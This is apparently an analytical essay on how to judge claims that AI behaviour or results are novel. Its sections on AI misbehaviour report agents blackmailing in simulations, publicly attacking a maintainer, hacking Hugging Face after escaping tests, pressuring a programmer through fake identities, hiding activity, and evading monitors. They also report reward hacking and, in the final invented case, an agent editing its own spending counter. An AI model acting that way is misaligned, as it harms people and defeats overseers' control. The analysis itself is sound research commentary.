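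Most of the cited papers did not come close enough to justify the hedging. On the 40 questions, the systems described 43 papers as answering the question or differing from it in only one important respect. Separate checks found that 34 of these descriptions were wrong, and the systems themselves rejected 31 of the 34 when Zyskind asked them to check the papers one at a time.

Seeing a closely related paper seems to cause much of the hedging. In another test, Zyskind altered questions that published papers had answered, so that searches found no answers to the new versions. Each system received four related papers. When Zyskind replaced the closest one with a paper that only shared the topic, the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. More capable models judged more accurately whether a question was open, but their ordinary answers also differed more from those judgments.

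All 40 questions behind the 98% figure were supposed to be open, so a system that answered "unstudied" every time would have scored 100%. The evidence that they were open relied on reviewers having accepted the papers as new, a judgment that itself rested partly on not finding earlier work. A better test mixed studied and unstudied questions and had each system run its own web search. With the two kinds weighted equally, the systems judged 89% to 99% of the questions correctly.

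Even that finding may not apply to a case like Aletheia's answer to problem 1089. Zyskind wrote the studied questions from published papers that answer them, so each answer was in a paper about the question's subject. Such seeded items are easier to find than a remark in a 1981 paper whose authors had never heard of the question. A model that recognizes nearly every precedent it encounters may still fail to find a remark like that.

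Anyone checking a claim of novelty should treat a chatbot's ordinary answer as a list of papers to read. If the answer is that earlier work has largely settled the question, the reader can open the papers and check. This matters just as much for a critic who wants to show that a result is old, because the phrase "substantially studied" doesn't identify a precedent. If the answer is that the chatbot found nothing, the reader still doesn't know how much of the literature it searched, however confident the wording.

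Better prompting also helps. Zyskind had each system judge the question and check each cited paper separately, then put the results into a fixed template that began with the judgment. This raised the share of Astra's answers that plainly called an open question open from 8% to 95%. When all six systems worked from the same papers, the template raised the share from 52% to 92%. Just telling them to state their judgment first raised it only to 63%, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly studied.

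A searcher would need to be careful about using the Erdős problems as seeded items to measure how well a model finds obscure precedents. Papers and web pages now connect problem 1089 with the 1981 remark and problem 397 with the Chinese test, so a model with web access can look up those connections, and a newer model may have learned them in training. The searcher would need equally obscure precedents whose connection to a problem nobody has yet written about.

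## Searching the records of AI misbehaviour

Anyone who says an AI system has misbehaved in a new way needs a record of earlier misbehaviour to compare it with. Laboratories publish some of their test results, companies disclose some incidents, and a few groups collect whatever they can find. Three claims of novelty from 2026 relied on different records, covering AI systems in everyday use, one company's past security incidents, and one institute's past tests.

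### An agent's attack on a programmer

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets language models act online with little supervision. The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

In a first account, quoted by Willison (2026), Shambaugh wrote "I don't know of a prior incident" of this category "in the wild". In follow-up posts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh called the case "first-of-its-kind". The later wording is a claim about everything AI agents had done until then, not only about what Shambaugh knew.

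The words "in the wild" matter because agents had already used people's reputations against them in laboratory tests. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) describes simulations in which 16 models from several developers handled a fictional company's email. The models learned that an executive was about to replace them and was having an affair. Given the same prompt, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of attempts and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

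These simulations are a precedent for an agent that threatens someone's reputation to get its way. They differ from Shambaugh's case in that the researchers had deliberately closed off gentler options, and the agents privately threatened to reveal a secret rather than attacking someone in public. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing the behaviour, so rerunning the test on current models might not reproduce it, and a searcher would have to find the precedent in the old report.

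Anthropic also wrote in 2025 that it knew of no such case in real use, at its own company or any other. This supports Shambaugh a little, but it is another search that found nothing and whose coverage is unknown, and the statement was months old by February. Willison mentions a milder case from December 2025, when agents in the AI Village project sent well-known open-source programmers unwanted "acts of kindness". That is a precedent for agents bothering programmers, but not for publicly attacking one to get code accepted.

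Shambaugh's claim was also likely to be true even before a search of the records. Shambaugh points out that OpenClaw had been available for only about two weeks, so agents of this kind had had little opportunity to do such a thing.

It is less certain that the agent acted on its own. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that it wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. By those estimates, the claim that this was the first autonomous attack of its kind has at most a 75% chance of being true, even if the search for precedents missed nothing.

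According to Shambaugh, the agent's account was active for 59 hours without a long break, and the attack appeared eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but the operator could have sent it an instruction at any point. The operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, but nobody can verify that denial.

Shambaugh lists the lack of earlier attacks as evidence that a person was behind this one. The reasoning is sound, but it weakens the claim that an AI system did something new, because the rarer autonomous attacks have been, the more likely it is that a person was behind what looks like the first one.

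### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had broken into some of its systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the intrusion from start to finish, which made it "different from anything we had handled before in one important way".

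This claim is narrow and probably true. It covers only the company's own past incidents, which its staff can look up. They could be wrong only if they had missed an earlier intrusion by an agent or mistaken it for a person's work. The company said the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting.

Other organisations then made broader claims. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had breached Hugging Face during a test (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). It called the breach "an unprecedented incident" in a statement quoted in *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace*. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) called it "the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack".

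The word "unprecedented" was wrong if it meant that no AI model under test had ever broken into an outside organisation's systems unasked. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had done so in January. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* recounts how the model accidentally made its task impossible, tried and failed to abort it, and then broke into a third party's machine. OpenAI could still defend a narrower claim, because its models had found their own way out of the test environment, whereas Anthropic had connected Claude to the internet by mistake. OpenAI later told ITPro only that it had found no other activity of its agents "matching the severity or scale" of the Hugging Face case.

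The January incident does not refute the Cloud Security Alliance's claim, because nobody had publicly documented the incident by July. But the claim depends heavily on the word "autonomous". Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) contrasts the intrusion with earlier attacks that used AI for single tasks, such as writing phishing emails. Some earlier attacks fell between the two, such as the espionage campaign Anthropic described in November 2025, in which AI did most of the work and people made a few key decisions.

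When OpenAI identified the intruder, the relevant set of past cases changed. The event had looked like a cyberattack by someone using agents, but now it looked like models cheating on a test, which AI systems have done for years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that the case is "in some sense" not new, because it combines this old behaviour with models' recently acquired hacking skill.

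AI systems have long found ways to achieve a goal as stated while violating its intent, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the incidents of 2026 to this behaviour. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has kept a public list of examples since 2018. In one, a program won at noughts and crosses on a huge board by playing so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed.

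That is a precedent for winning by disabling something the designers expected the program to leave alone, but not for breaking into another company. Lists of specification gaming are most useful for refuting broad claims, such as that no AI system had ever found a harmful shortcut before.

### Fake identities in a government test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models for the British government. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models that had internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities and used them to press a programmer to accept malicious code into a public project, but the programmer refused.

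AISI reported "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and called what had happened "possible, sustained, and new". It was comparing the behaviour mostly with its own experience, since it wrote that "we" had not seen such risks appear "this clearly" in the real world without specific prompting. But AISI had not finished searching even that record, because it was still auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have overlooked. The words "this clearly" also make the claim hard to refute, because AISI could accept almost any earlier case and still call it less clear.

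Much of what the agents did had happened before, outside AISI's experience. Two of the earlier cases in the table come from *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), which collected users' posts about misbehaving AI systems. Another is in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* (2026).

| What agents did in AISI's test | Earlier case outside AISI |
|---|---|
| Deceived someone without instructions to do so | An agent pretended for seven hours to be a different model (by March 2026) |
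| Pressed a programmer to accept code | The attack on Shambaugh (February 2026), if the agent acted alone |
| Tried to spread malicious code among real developers | An agent published malicious packages in a public code registry (by March 2026) |
| Left messages for other agents to use | Agents shared answers on a German wiki (May 2026) |
| Used several invented people to press a programmer | None among these sources |

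The evidence for the two cases from *Scheming in the wild* is weak because it comes from what users posted or passed on. Even so, the most defensible claim of novelty is in the last row, and it is much narrower than calling the behaviour "new".

Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about four other incidents involving its models, one of them with Mythos 5. It considers them more severe than anything it had reported before, but not a new kind of misalignment (Anthropic, 2026). It describes them as biased reasoning and recklessness, categories so broad that precedents are easy to find, and it already had milder examples of both.

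Anthropic also gives more specific reasons. Each incident involved one model working on its task, without coordinating with other agents or trying to evade oversight. These reasons don't apply to AISI's case, which Anthropic left for a later assessment. There, one agent offered to collaborate with others and, after being challenged, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI and Anthropic may both be right, since they were describing different incidents at different levels of detail.

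### What the incident records contain

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harmful events involving AI, drawn largely from news reports. If an event has the same causes, harms and AI system as an incident already in the database, the editors record it as a "variant" under the first reported incident. A variant doesn't need to have been reported elsewhere, so the database can include cases that journalists ignored. But a searcher who reads only the main entries will miss the variants, and the first reported incident may not be the first that occurred.

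The database also suggests similar incidents automatically, but this is a poor way to find precedents. For the AISI case, *Incident 1633* (AI Incident Database, 2026), its three suggestions, based on similar text, are defamation through a search engine's autocomplete, a facial recognition trial at a London carnival, and a robot that killed a factory worker. The editors added a more relevant case, in which a Meta model exploited a weakness in another company's service during a test, but they date it to August, after the AISI incident.

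The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that includes the entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). The entry's AI-generated summary repeats that people had described the incident as unprecedented, so citing it as confirmation would count the original claim twice.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compiled the catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* for its Frontier Risk Report of February and March 2026. In June, the catalogue listed 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR had found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests but included only those that seemed most interesting in a quick review. Leaving out routine cases makes the catalogue easier to read,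 but someone searching it is more likely to miss an ordinary precedent.

Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. This is probably due more to how much Anthropic discloses than to how often its models misbehave. METR also excludes tests designed to elicit misbehaviour, so it would leave out the blackmail simulations. It warns that companies may have missed much more severe incidents or kept them private.

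Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched the social network X for posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI together with words for deception, disobedience or alarm. They kept only posts with an image or a link to a chatbot conversation, which left about 3.4 million. One language model narrowed these to 183,420, and a second scored them for evidence of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers did not intend. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour. The attack on Shambaugh scored highest.

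Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the scoring on 52 posts and found that the model agreed with human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. This test measured how well the model judged the posts it was given, not how many incidents the search found. The search missed anything that users described in neutral words, posted without a picture or put on another site. They also excluded experiments, and found no examples of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They explain that sandbagging is specific to tests, so its absence from their list is not evidence that it is rare.

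### Incidents that come to light late

A record cannot include an incident that nobody has noticed yet. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. This first scan missed the January incident, the fourth now known, because the AI agent Anthropic used to select the transcripts had left out the set that contained it.

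Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that had signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found all four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The four incidents effectively served as seeded items, but finding all four shows, with 95% confidence, only that the coverage is at least 0.05^(1/4), or about 0.47. Even that figure may be too high, because Anthropic knew about the four incidents when it designed the scan.

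Searches that use a model to read transcripts can also miss cases systematically. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which worried it most. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted this. If models that misbehave tend to write such justifications, automatic searches will tend to miss the cases that matter.

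OpenAI's agents had made thousands of edits to the German wiki by the time outside researchers reported them. According to a TechCrunch excerpt in the database, the agents seem to have worked together there for over a month without OpenAI's knowledge. ITPro mentions a later Reuters report that they had used ten more websites in a similar way. OpenAI said it was prioritizing its review of the most severe cases. That is sensible for safety, but it means that minor cases will become public last, and they can refute a claim to be first just as well as severe ones. If only half of the incidents from one spring are public by August, even a perfect search of public records that month has a coverage of 0.5 for that spring.

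Disputes over what happened make precedents harder to recognize. The database describes the agents on the German wiki as "apparently linked" to OpenAI, which objects to calling their activity hacking. Someone searching for hacking by OpenAI's models might miss the case or reject it. Doubts about whether an agent acted on its own can also hide precedents. If readers dismissed earlier attacks by agents as the work of people, as many did with the posts on Moltbook, some precedents may be recorded as hoaxes.

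### Estimating what the lists miss

Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the AI Incident Database and similar collections systematically under-represent scheming. Researchers could estimate by how much using capture-recapture, which requires knowing how many incidents two lists share. The lists would need to cover the same period and kinds of behaviour, and to describe each incident in enough detail to match it across them.

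Some of this data is already available. The AI Incident Database offers its whole collection for download, and METR publishes its cases with links to the originals. Researchers would also need to know where each list's cases came from to tell whether the compilers found them independently.

To measure how much these records overlap, their compilers would first have to agree on what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the 19 actions AISI reported across 10 runs. Anthropic groups four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same target into one incident. METR selects individual cases from its tests. Without a common unit, the measured overlap depends partly on how each source counts incidents.

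Matching errors could also change the result greatly. Suppose, as an invented example, that the AI Incident Database contained 20 scheming incidents from the same five months as the 698 from X, and that researchers matched five of them to incidents from X. The estimated total would be 698 × 20 / 5, or about 2,800 incidents, and the two lists together would cover about 26% of them. If the researchers had missed three matches, counting those would lower the estimate to about 1,750 and raise the coverage to about 41%.

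The result also depends on which lists are compared. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely heavily on the news, so they probably miss many of the same incidents, and comparing them would make both look more complete than they are. Comparing METR's catalogue with Shaffer Shane and colleagues' collection from X would make both look less complete than they are. METR's catalogue includes many incidents from tests and the collection from X excludes them, so the two would share few cases even if each were nearly complete for its own subject.

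### Whether a behaviour is new and whether it is dangerous

AISI wrote that its agents' behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new" and that this alone deserved attention. Sustained attempts to deceive real people would deserve attention even after dozens of earlier cases. Precedents can make a behaviour more worrying, because they show that it recurs. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar behaviour in several developers' models suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training.

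Familiar behaviour can do serious damage. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a system holding two and a half years of students' work, one of many cases in their collection in which agents destroyed data or software. One behaviour they call novel is a model treating a real conversation as a test. This might lead to harm in some settings, but its novelty alone doesn't make it an emergency.

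To judge how dangerous a behaviour is, people need to know how often it occurs and how much harm it could do. Anthropic simulated one of the situations in which its models had misbehaved. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures apply outside a simulation, but they are far more useful for assessing the risk than knowing whether an earlier model had ever done the same thing.

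For Shambaugh, too, the danger doesn't depend on whether the behaviour was new, or even on whether the agent acted on its own. If it did, other agents might do the same. If its operator directed it, people now have an easy way to harass others that is hard to trace.

Treating a lack of known precedents as evidence of safety is a more serious mistake. AISI had not told its agents to avoid manipulating people, because this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. These tests had no purpose-built live monitoring, so a lack of earlier cases in AISI's records could mean either that there were none or that nobody had noticed them.

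## Ways to show novelty without searching for precedents

When the records are poor, a claimant may do better to design a test in which a precedent is unlikely from the start than to try to raise the search's coverage. If a precedent has only a 3% chance of existing, the claim meets a 5% standard before anyone searches. In practice, someone still has to check that the test kept precedents out, which also requires a search.

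### Questions with unpublished answers

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten research questions in an experiment called First Proof. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that each question came from the research of one team member, who had already solved it, usually in five pages or less. The answers had never appeared on the internet, in a talk or in any public forum. The team posted them encrypted and revealed them about a week later. Until then, AI systems could search the web freely.

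First Proof contains mathematical questions whose answers are known to the people who asked them but haven't been made public. A model can't have copied those answers, so First Proof tests for independent rediscovery. This makes it useful for judging whether a model originated its answer, even though a correct answer isn't new to mathematics.

The main risk is that an answer is public without the questioner knowing. The team tried about 20 questions on Gemini and GPT models and kept only those for which the models revealed no earlier answer that the team had missed. This was an ordinary search for precedents, and it missed at least one. Soon after the release, a partial proof for question 1 turned up in an archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, the mathematician who had posed the question. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026)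 reports that Hairer had overlooked the proof when he chose the question.

Two other questions had close precedents. Question 9 extends a theorem that Joe Kileel, who set the question, had published with two colleagues in 2024. *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) reported that a nearly identical proof already existed. Tammy Kolda, who set question 10, searched for four technical words after reading a model's answer and found the answer's main idea in a 2016 paper.

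In the team's own tests, the best public models answered only questions 9 and 10 correctly. Two questions chosen at random from the ten would both be among the three with known traces only one time in 15. That suggests the precedents helped. But Kolda looked for a precedent because a model had answered her question, and similar searches might have turned up traces for other questions. A precedent also wasn't always enough. One model cited Hairer's sketch as if it were a detailed proof, and none filled in the gaps. On question 10, the model's method needed less computation than Kolda's.

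### How much the humans helped

The companies' systems did better than the public models. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists five answers that the company still considered likely to be correct after conceding that a sixth was wrong. Google DeepMind's Aletheia answered six questions correctly, according to most of the experts its developers consulted on each, although two of the seven experts on question 8 disagreed. Together, the two systems solved about eight of the ten questions.

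First Proof's rules did not allow human mathematical input, but OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful earlier. They also asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts commented, and chose the best of several attempts for some questions. Identifying a promising approach can be a large part of solving a problem, so it is hard to say how much of these proofs the model originated. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation.

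Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) say in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that they pasted in the questions unchanged and that nobody intervened while the system worked. They did use their own expertise to choose between the answers of two versions of Aletheia, which could raise the score but could not add an idea to a proof. They emailed their answers to the First Proof team 52 minutes before the deadline, so Aletheia cannot have copied the official solutions.

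Outsiders could not verify what had happened inside either company. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that outside groups using public models had solved only three questions in total. It listed undisclosed human input, better unreleased models, and better software around those models as possible reasons for the gap.

For the second round, in June, the organisers ran every system themselves, with no human interaction. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) also describes stricter checks on the questions. Question authors tested them only on models whose providers had agreed not to keep the data. Two candidate questions were dropped at this stage because a model's answer led to existing literature that settled them or nearly did.

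The organisers used much the same procedure in October. First Proof (2026) reported that the systems had 24 hours and that about 30 experts graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them.

| Round | Who ran the systems | Best single result | Solved by at least one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | The participants | 6 of 10 | About 8 |
| June 2026 | The organisers | 6 of 10 | 7 |
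| October 2026 | The organisers | 9 of 10 | 10 |

These later rounds largely rule out human help, but a model can still borrow a method. In June, three systems solved a geometry problem set by Richard Schwartz, all by adapting his published proof of a similar result. Some of the answers followed his paper line by line and kept his labels for the points without crediting him. On another problem, about equations with random terms, one system's proof differed from the human one and established a stronger intermediate result. It relied on a known lemma, but used it in a way the human solution did not. All three referees called the proof essentially flawless, and the organisers described it as novel in their summary.

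Two correct answers in the same test can differ greatly in novelty. *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026) reports that Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the problems left unsolved in June were further from published work in their subject and approach, but not necessarily harder. If so, a high score partly reflects how close the questions were to what the models had read. In October, the referees found adequate citations in only 4 of the 10 answers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three of the five systems, including the two best, had web search turned on, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The organisers published the systems' logs, which can help readers work out where a method came from.

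Each set of questions works only once. After the organisers publish the answers, later models can learn them in training.

### New and randomly generated questions

Testing a model on material that appeared after its knowledge cutoff takes less work. The RealMath benchmark, for example, automatically collects questions from papers posted after that date. A model without web access can't have read those papers, but the results in them may be older. If a paper from June restates a lemma from 1981, the model may have learned the lemma from the original.

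A model's stated cutoff may also be misleading. Ai2, which makes the Olmo models, describes research showing that the stated cutoff often doesn't match how recent a model's information is on particular topics. Testing a model on events before its cutoff is worse because, as Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu point out about financial forecasting, nobody can tell whether the model predicted an event or recalled it from its training data.

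Random questions avoid the problem of dates. Suppose a program asks a model to multiply two random 20-digit numbers. There are 9 × 10¹⁹ such numbers, so there are 8.1 × 10³⁹ possible questions. Suppose also that the training data contains 100 trillion tokens, or 10¹⁴, and that every token is somehow a different worked example of this kind. The chance that the data contains a given random question would still be at most

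10¹⁴ / (8.1 × 10³⁹) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻²⁶

Even for a test of 1,000 questions, the chance that the training data contains any of them is below 10⁻²², so no search is needed to rule out a stored answer. GPT-3's three-digit sums do need a search, because there are only about 800,000 of them.

However, the calculation doesn't rule out a stored method. Long multiplication breaks the problem of multiplying two 20-digit numbers into 400 products of single digits and then adds them. There are only 100 different products to learn, from 0 × 0 to 9 × 9, and many web pages explain the procedure. A model that has learned the table and the procedure can answer all 8.1 × 10³⁹ questions without inventing anything.

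The same is true of puzzles that a program makes by putting random names and numbers into a fixed set of stories. With 50 stories, it might generate 10³⁰ different puzzles. But if the training data contains equivalents of 40 of the stories, 80% of the puzzles have a semantic duplicate there, although probably none appears word for word. For a claim about reasoning, the relevant count is 50, the number of kinds of puzzle.

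A random test also needs many possible answers. A model that guesses will get about half of yes-or-no questions right. It would get ten in a row right about once in 1,000 attempts, which isn't very rare if many people are testing many models.

Researchers can make it less likely that a system is relying on a stored method by inventing the rules as well as the questions, as Sun and colleagues did with their robot-sorting puzzles. They still have to search for precedents, because people tend to invent rules that resemble ones they know. For example, a puzzle with strange symbols may be ordinary arithmetic with the digits renamed.

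### Models that have read only old text

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested a more ambitious test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. If it did, the result would be more than a century old, but the model could not have learned it from anyone.

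Instructing a modern model to forget everything after 1911 is a poor substitute for training one only on text from before then. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that showing a modern model examples of period prose did not make it write consistently in that style. After the model was finetuned on such prose, its output fooled an automatic judge, but human readers could still tell the difference. A modern model's knowledge is probably even harder to suppress than its style.

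Several people have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of text, all supposedly from before 1931. They call such models "contamination-free by construction", but on the same page they report that talkie contains information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations.

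Later text can get in because a library has recorded the wrong date for a book, or because an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues found that software based on language models can also insert modern facts when it transcribes scanned pages. The researchers had tried to remove later documents with a program that looked for telltale runs of words, but it missed some.

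Asking the model about later events is a good way to find a large leak, but it can easily miss a small one. Suppose talkie's documents average 5,000 tokens, so that there are 52 million of them. If one in 100,000 were a later document that the filter had missed, there would be 520. A single relativity textbook among them could spoil Hassabis's test, and questions about presidents would not reveal it. Before running the test, researchers could plant some later documents in the collection and count how many the filter catches. They could also search the text for the vocabulary of the discovery. Both methods are much easier here than with an ordinary model, because the researchers have the whole training set and know what they are looking for.

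The later stages of training can also leak modern knowledge into a model. Levine and colleagues used one Claude model to rate talkie's answers, and finetuned talkie on its conversations with another Claude model. After this process, an earlier version of talkie wrote in the style of internet lists. Evidence of a discovery would be more convincing if it came from the model before these stages.

So far, such models have done little that would count as a discovery. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text some examples of Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new programs, with 100 attempts at each. The only correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best case, the model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.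 They think this suggests the model understood inverse functions. It may have, but a model that makes small random changes to an example could also find this decoder in 100 attempts.

Another model, Machina Mirabilis, was trained only on text written before 1900. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), its developer, Michael Hla, described to it experiments that puzzled physicists at the time. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it usually failed, and it often seemed to be imitating the language of old physics without understanding it. One good sentence among many bad ones is weak evidence, especially when the person choosing it knows the right answer. Hla also gave the model the elevator thought experiment that had helped lead Einstein to general relativity, so a success there would have come partly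 from the prompt.

By September 2026, no model of this kind had come close to arriving at general relativity. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models can't do so in principle, because they lack a way to form new explanatory hypotheses when there is little data to generalize from. The experiments don't settle this, because Talkie is far smaller than the leading models and was trained on far less text. Its failures may be due more to its size than to a limit of language models in general.

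Judges would also have to decide in advance what counts as success. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and had predicted that gravity bends light. Mathematicians had worked out most of the geometry he would need. A model that combined these into a vague theory of curved space would have done much less than one that derived the equations of 1915. Good predictions wouldn't be enough. Senthil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues trained a model on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. It learned something about the orbits, but produced a different, incorrect law for each planetary system.

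### Problems that experts had failed to solve

Solving a famous open problem is good evidence of novelty because people have been searching for a solution for years. Suppose a solution is already in print, and each specialist has a 10% chance of having seen it. Two specialists would both miss it 81% of the time. Guruswami and Gopalan were in roughly this position before they learned of Alon's proof. Fifty specialists searching independently would all miss it only 0.5% of the time. Specialists read many of the same journals, so the true figure is higher, but fifty are still much less likely than two to all miss the solution.

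Goldberg's "I would have heard about it by now" reasoning works best for famous problems, because anyone who solved one would probably realize it and try to get credit.

Few of these advantages apply to an obscure problem. Howlett notes that people often miss solutions to the lesser-known Erdős problems because they are rarely worth submitting to a journal and later papers rarely cite them. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes one of these problems as the first that an AI system solved autonomously "with no prior literature found as of the date of this writing". This wording is appropriately careful, because the claim rests on a recent search by a few people.

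In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. His unit distance conjecture was that the number grows only slightly faster than *n* itself. An OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom contrast this conjecture, which had been the subject of many papers and partial results, with the many obscure Erdős problems that AI systems had solved by straightforward changes to well-known techniques. They call the solutions of this and two other famous Erdős problems a watershed. Bloom's view carries particular weight because he had criticized earlier uses of his list of Erdős problems to measure AI progress.

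Experts were more cautious about the method. Mullainathan called the disproof a real conceptual advance because the model had introduced some small new abstractions instead of relying on brute force, but he also said it had combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. If specialists have worked on a problem for a long time, it is very likely that nobody had published the result, but much less certain that nobody had used the ideas. Those who failed to solve it may not have read the paper containing the crucial technique, or may have read it without seeing the connection. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

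The same distinction applies to the counterexample in the invariant subspace problem, which Anthropic published in December 2026. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (a kind of space widely used in physics) maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the one containing only zero, into itself. Claude built an operator that does not. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators like this on other infinite-dimensional spaces by the 1980s, so this general kind of counterexample was not new. But decades of work on the problem make it very likely that nobody before Claude had found one on a Hilbert space.

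Experts on a problem also know old work much better than work from the past few days. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP on November 23, 2026. The result means, roughly, that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a large table of numbers in a reasonable number of steps. The question had been open since the late 1970s, and complexity theorists would almost certainly have known of an earlier published proof. But their decades of attention to the question couldn't establish which company's system had found a proof first, or whether somebody else had an unpublished one that week.

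It is best to choose the famous problems before any AI system solves them. Otherwise the attention a solution attracts may lead people to decide that the problem was famous. Adamczewski and Bloom did this with Epoch AI's set of 68 problems, which Bloom picked for difficulty and interest from the 652 still open on his site. They gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom expect any solution to contain important new ideas "with high probability". But as Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Howlett, "Nothing in math is totally without precedent", and even here an expert would have to read the proof to find out whether it contains such ideas.

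### Moves that people rarely make

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. Its 37th move in the second game, a stone placed unusually far from the edge of the board, astonished the commentators. AlphaGo included a neural network trained to predict human moves, and DeepMind's researchers reported that this network had estimated the chance of a person playing that move at about one in 10,000.

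This was good evidence that AlphaGo was not simply imitating what people usually did, but someone could still have played such a move before. If a situation comes up 30,000 times, a one in 10,000 choice should occur about three times.

Players also make rare moves often, because each position offers so many of them. After 36 moves, about 325 of the board's 361 points are still empty. If 300 of these each had a one in 10,000 chance, a person would choose one of them 3% of the time. In a game where each player makes about 100 moves, that would be roughly three such moves per player, if the estimates were accurate and most positions were like this one. Most of those moves would be mistakes. Move 37 stood out because it was rare and also helped to win the game.

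Whether AlphaGo's 37th move had a precedent depends on how specifically it is described. The exact arrangement of stones had almost certainly never occurred before, but that is true of most games by that point. Described more generally, the move was a shoulder hit, the standard technique of placing a stone diagonally above an opponent's. The interesting claim, at a level between these two, is that no strong player had used a shoulder hit so far from the edge in a similar position. Checking that would require defining "similar" and searching the records of human games.

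## Wording the claim and correcting it later

Suppose a software company gives each job of its coding agent a spending limit. A small program adds up what the agent spends on computing and stops it at the limit. One night the agent, close to its limit, edits the file that holds the running total and works on for three more hours. Nobody told it to do this, and its developers have never seen an agent do it. They want to say publicly that it is new. (The case is invented, and so are its numbers.)

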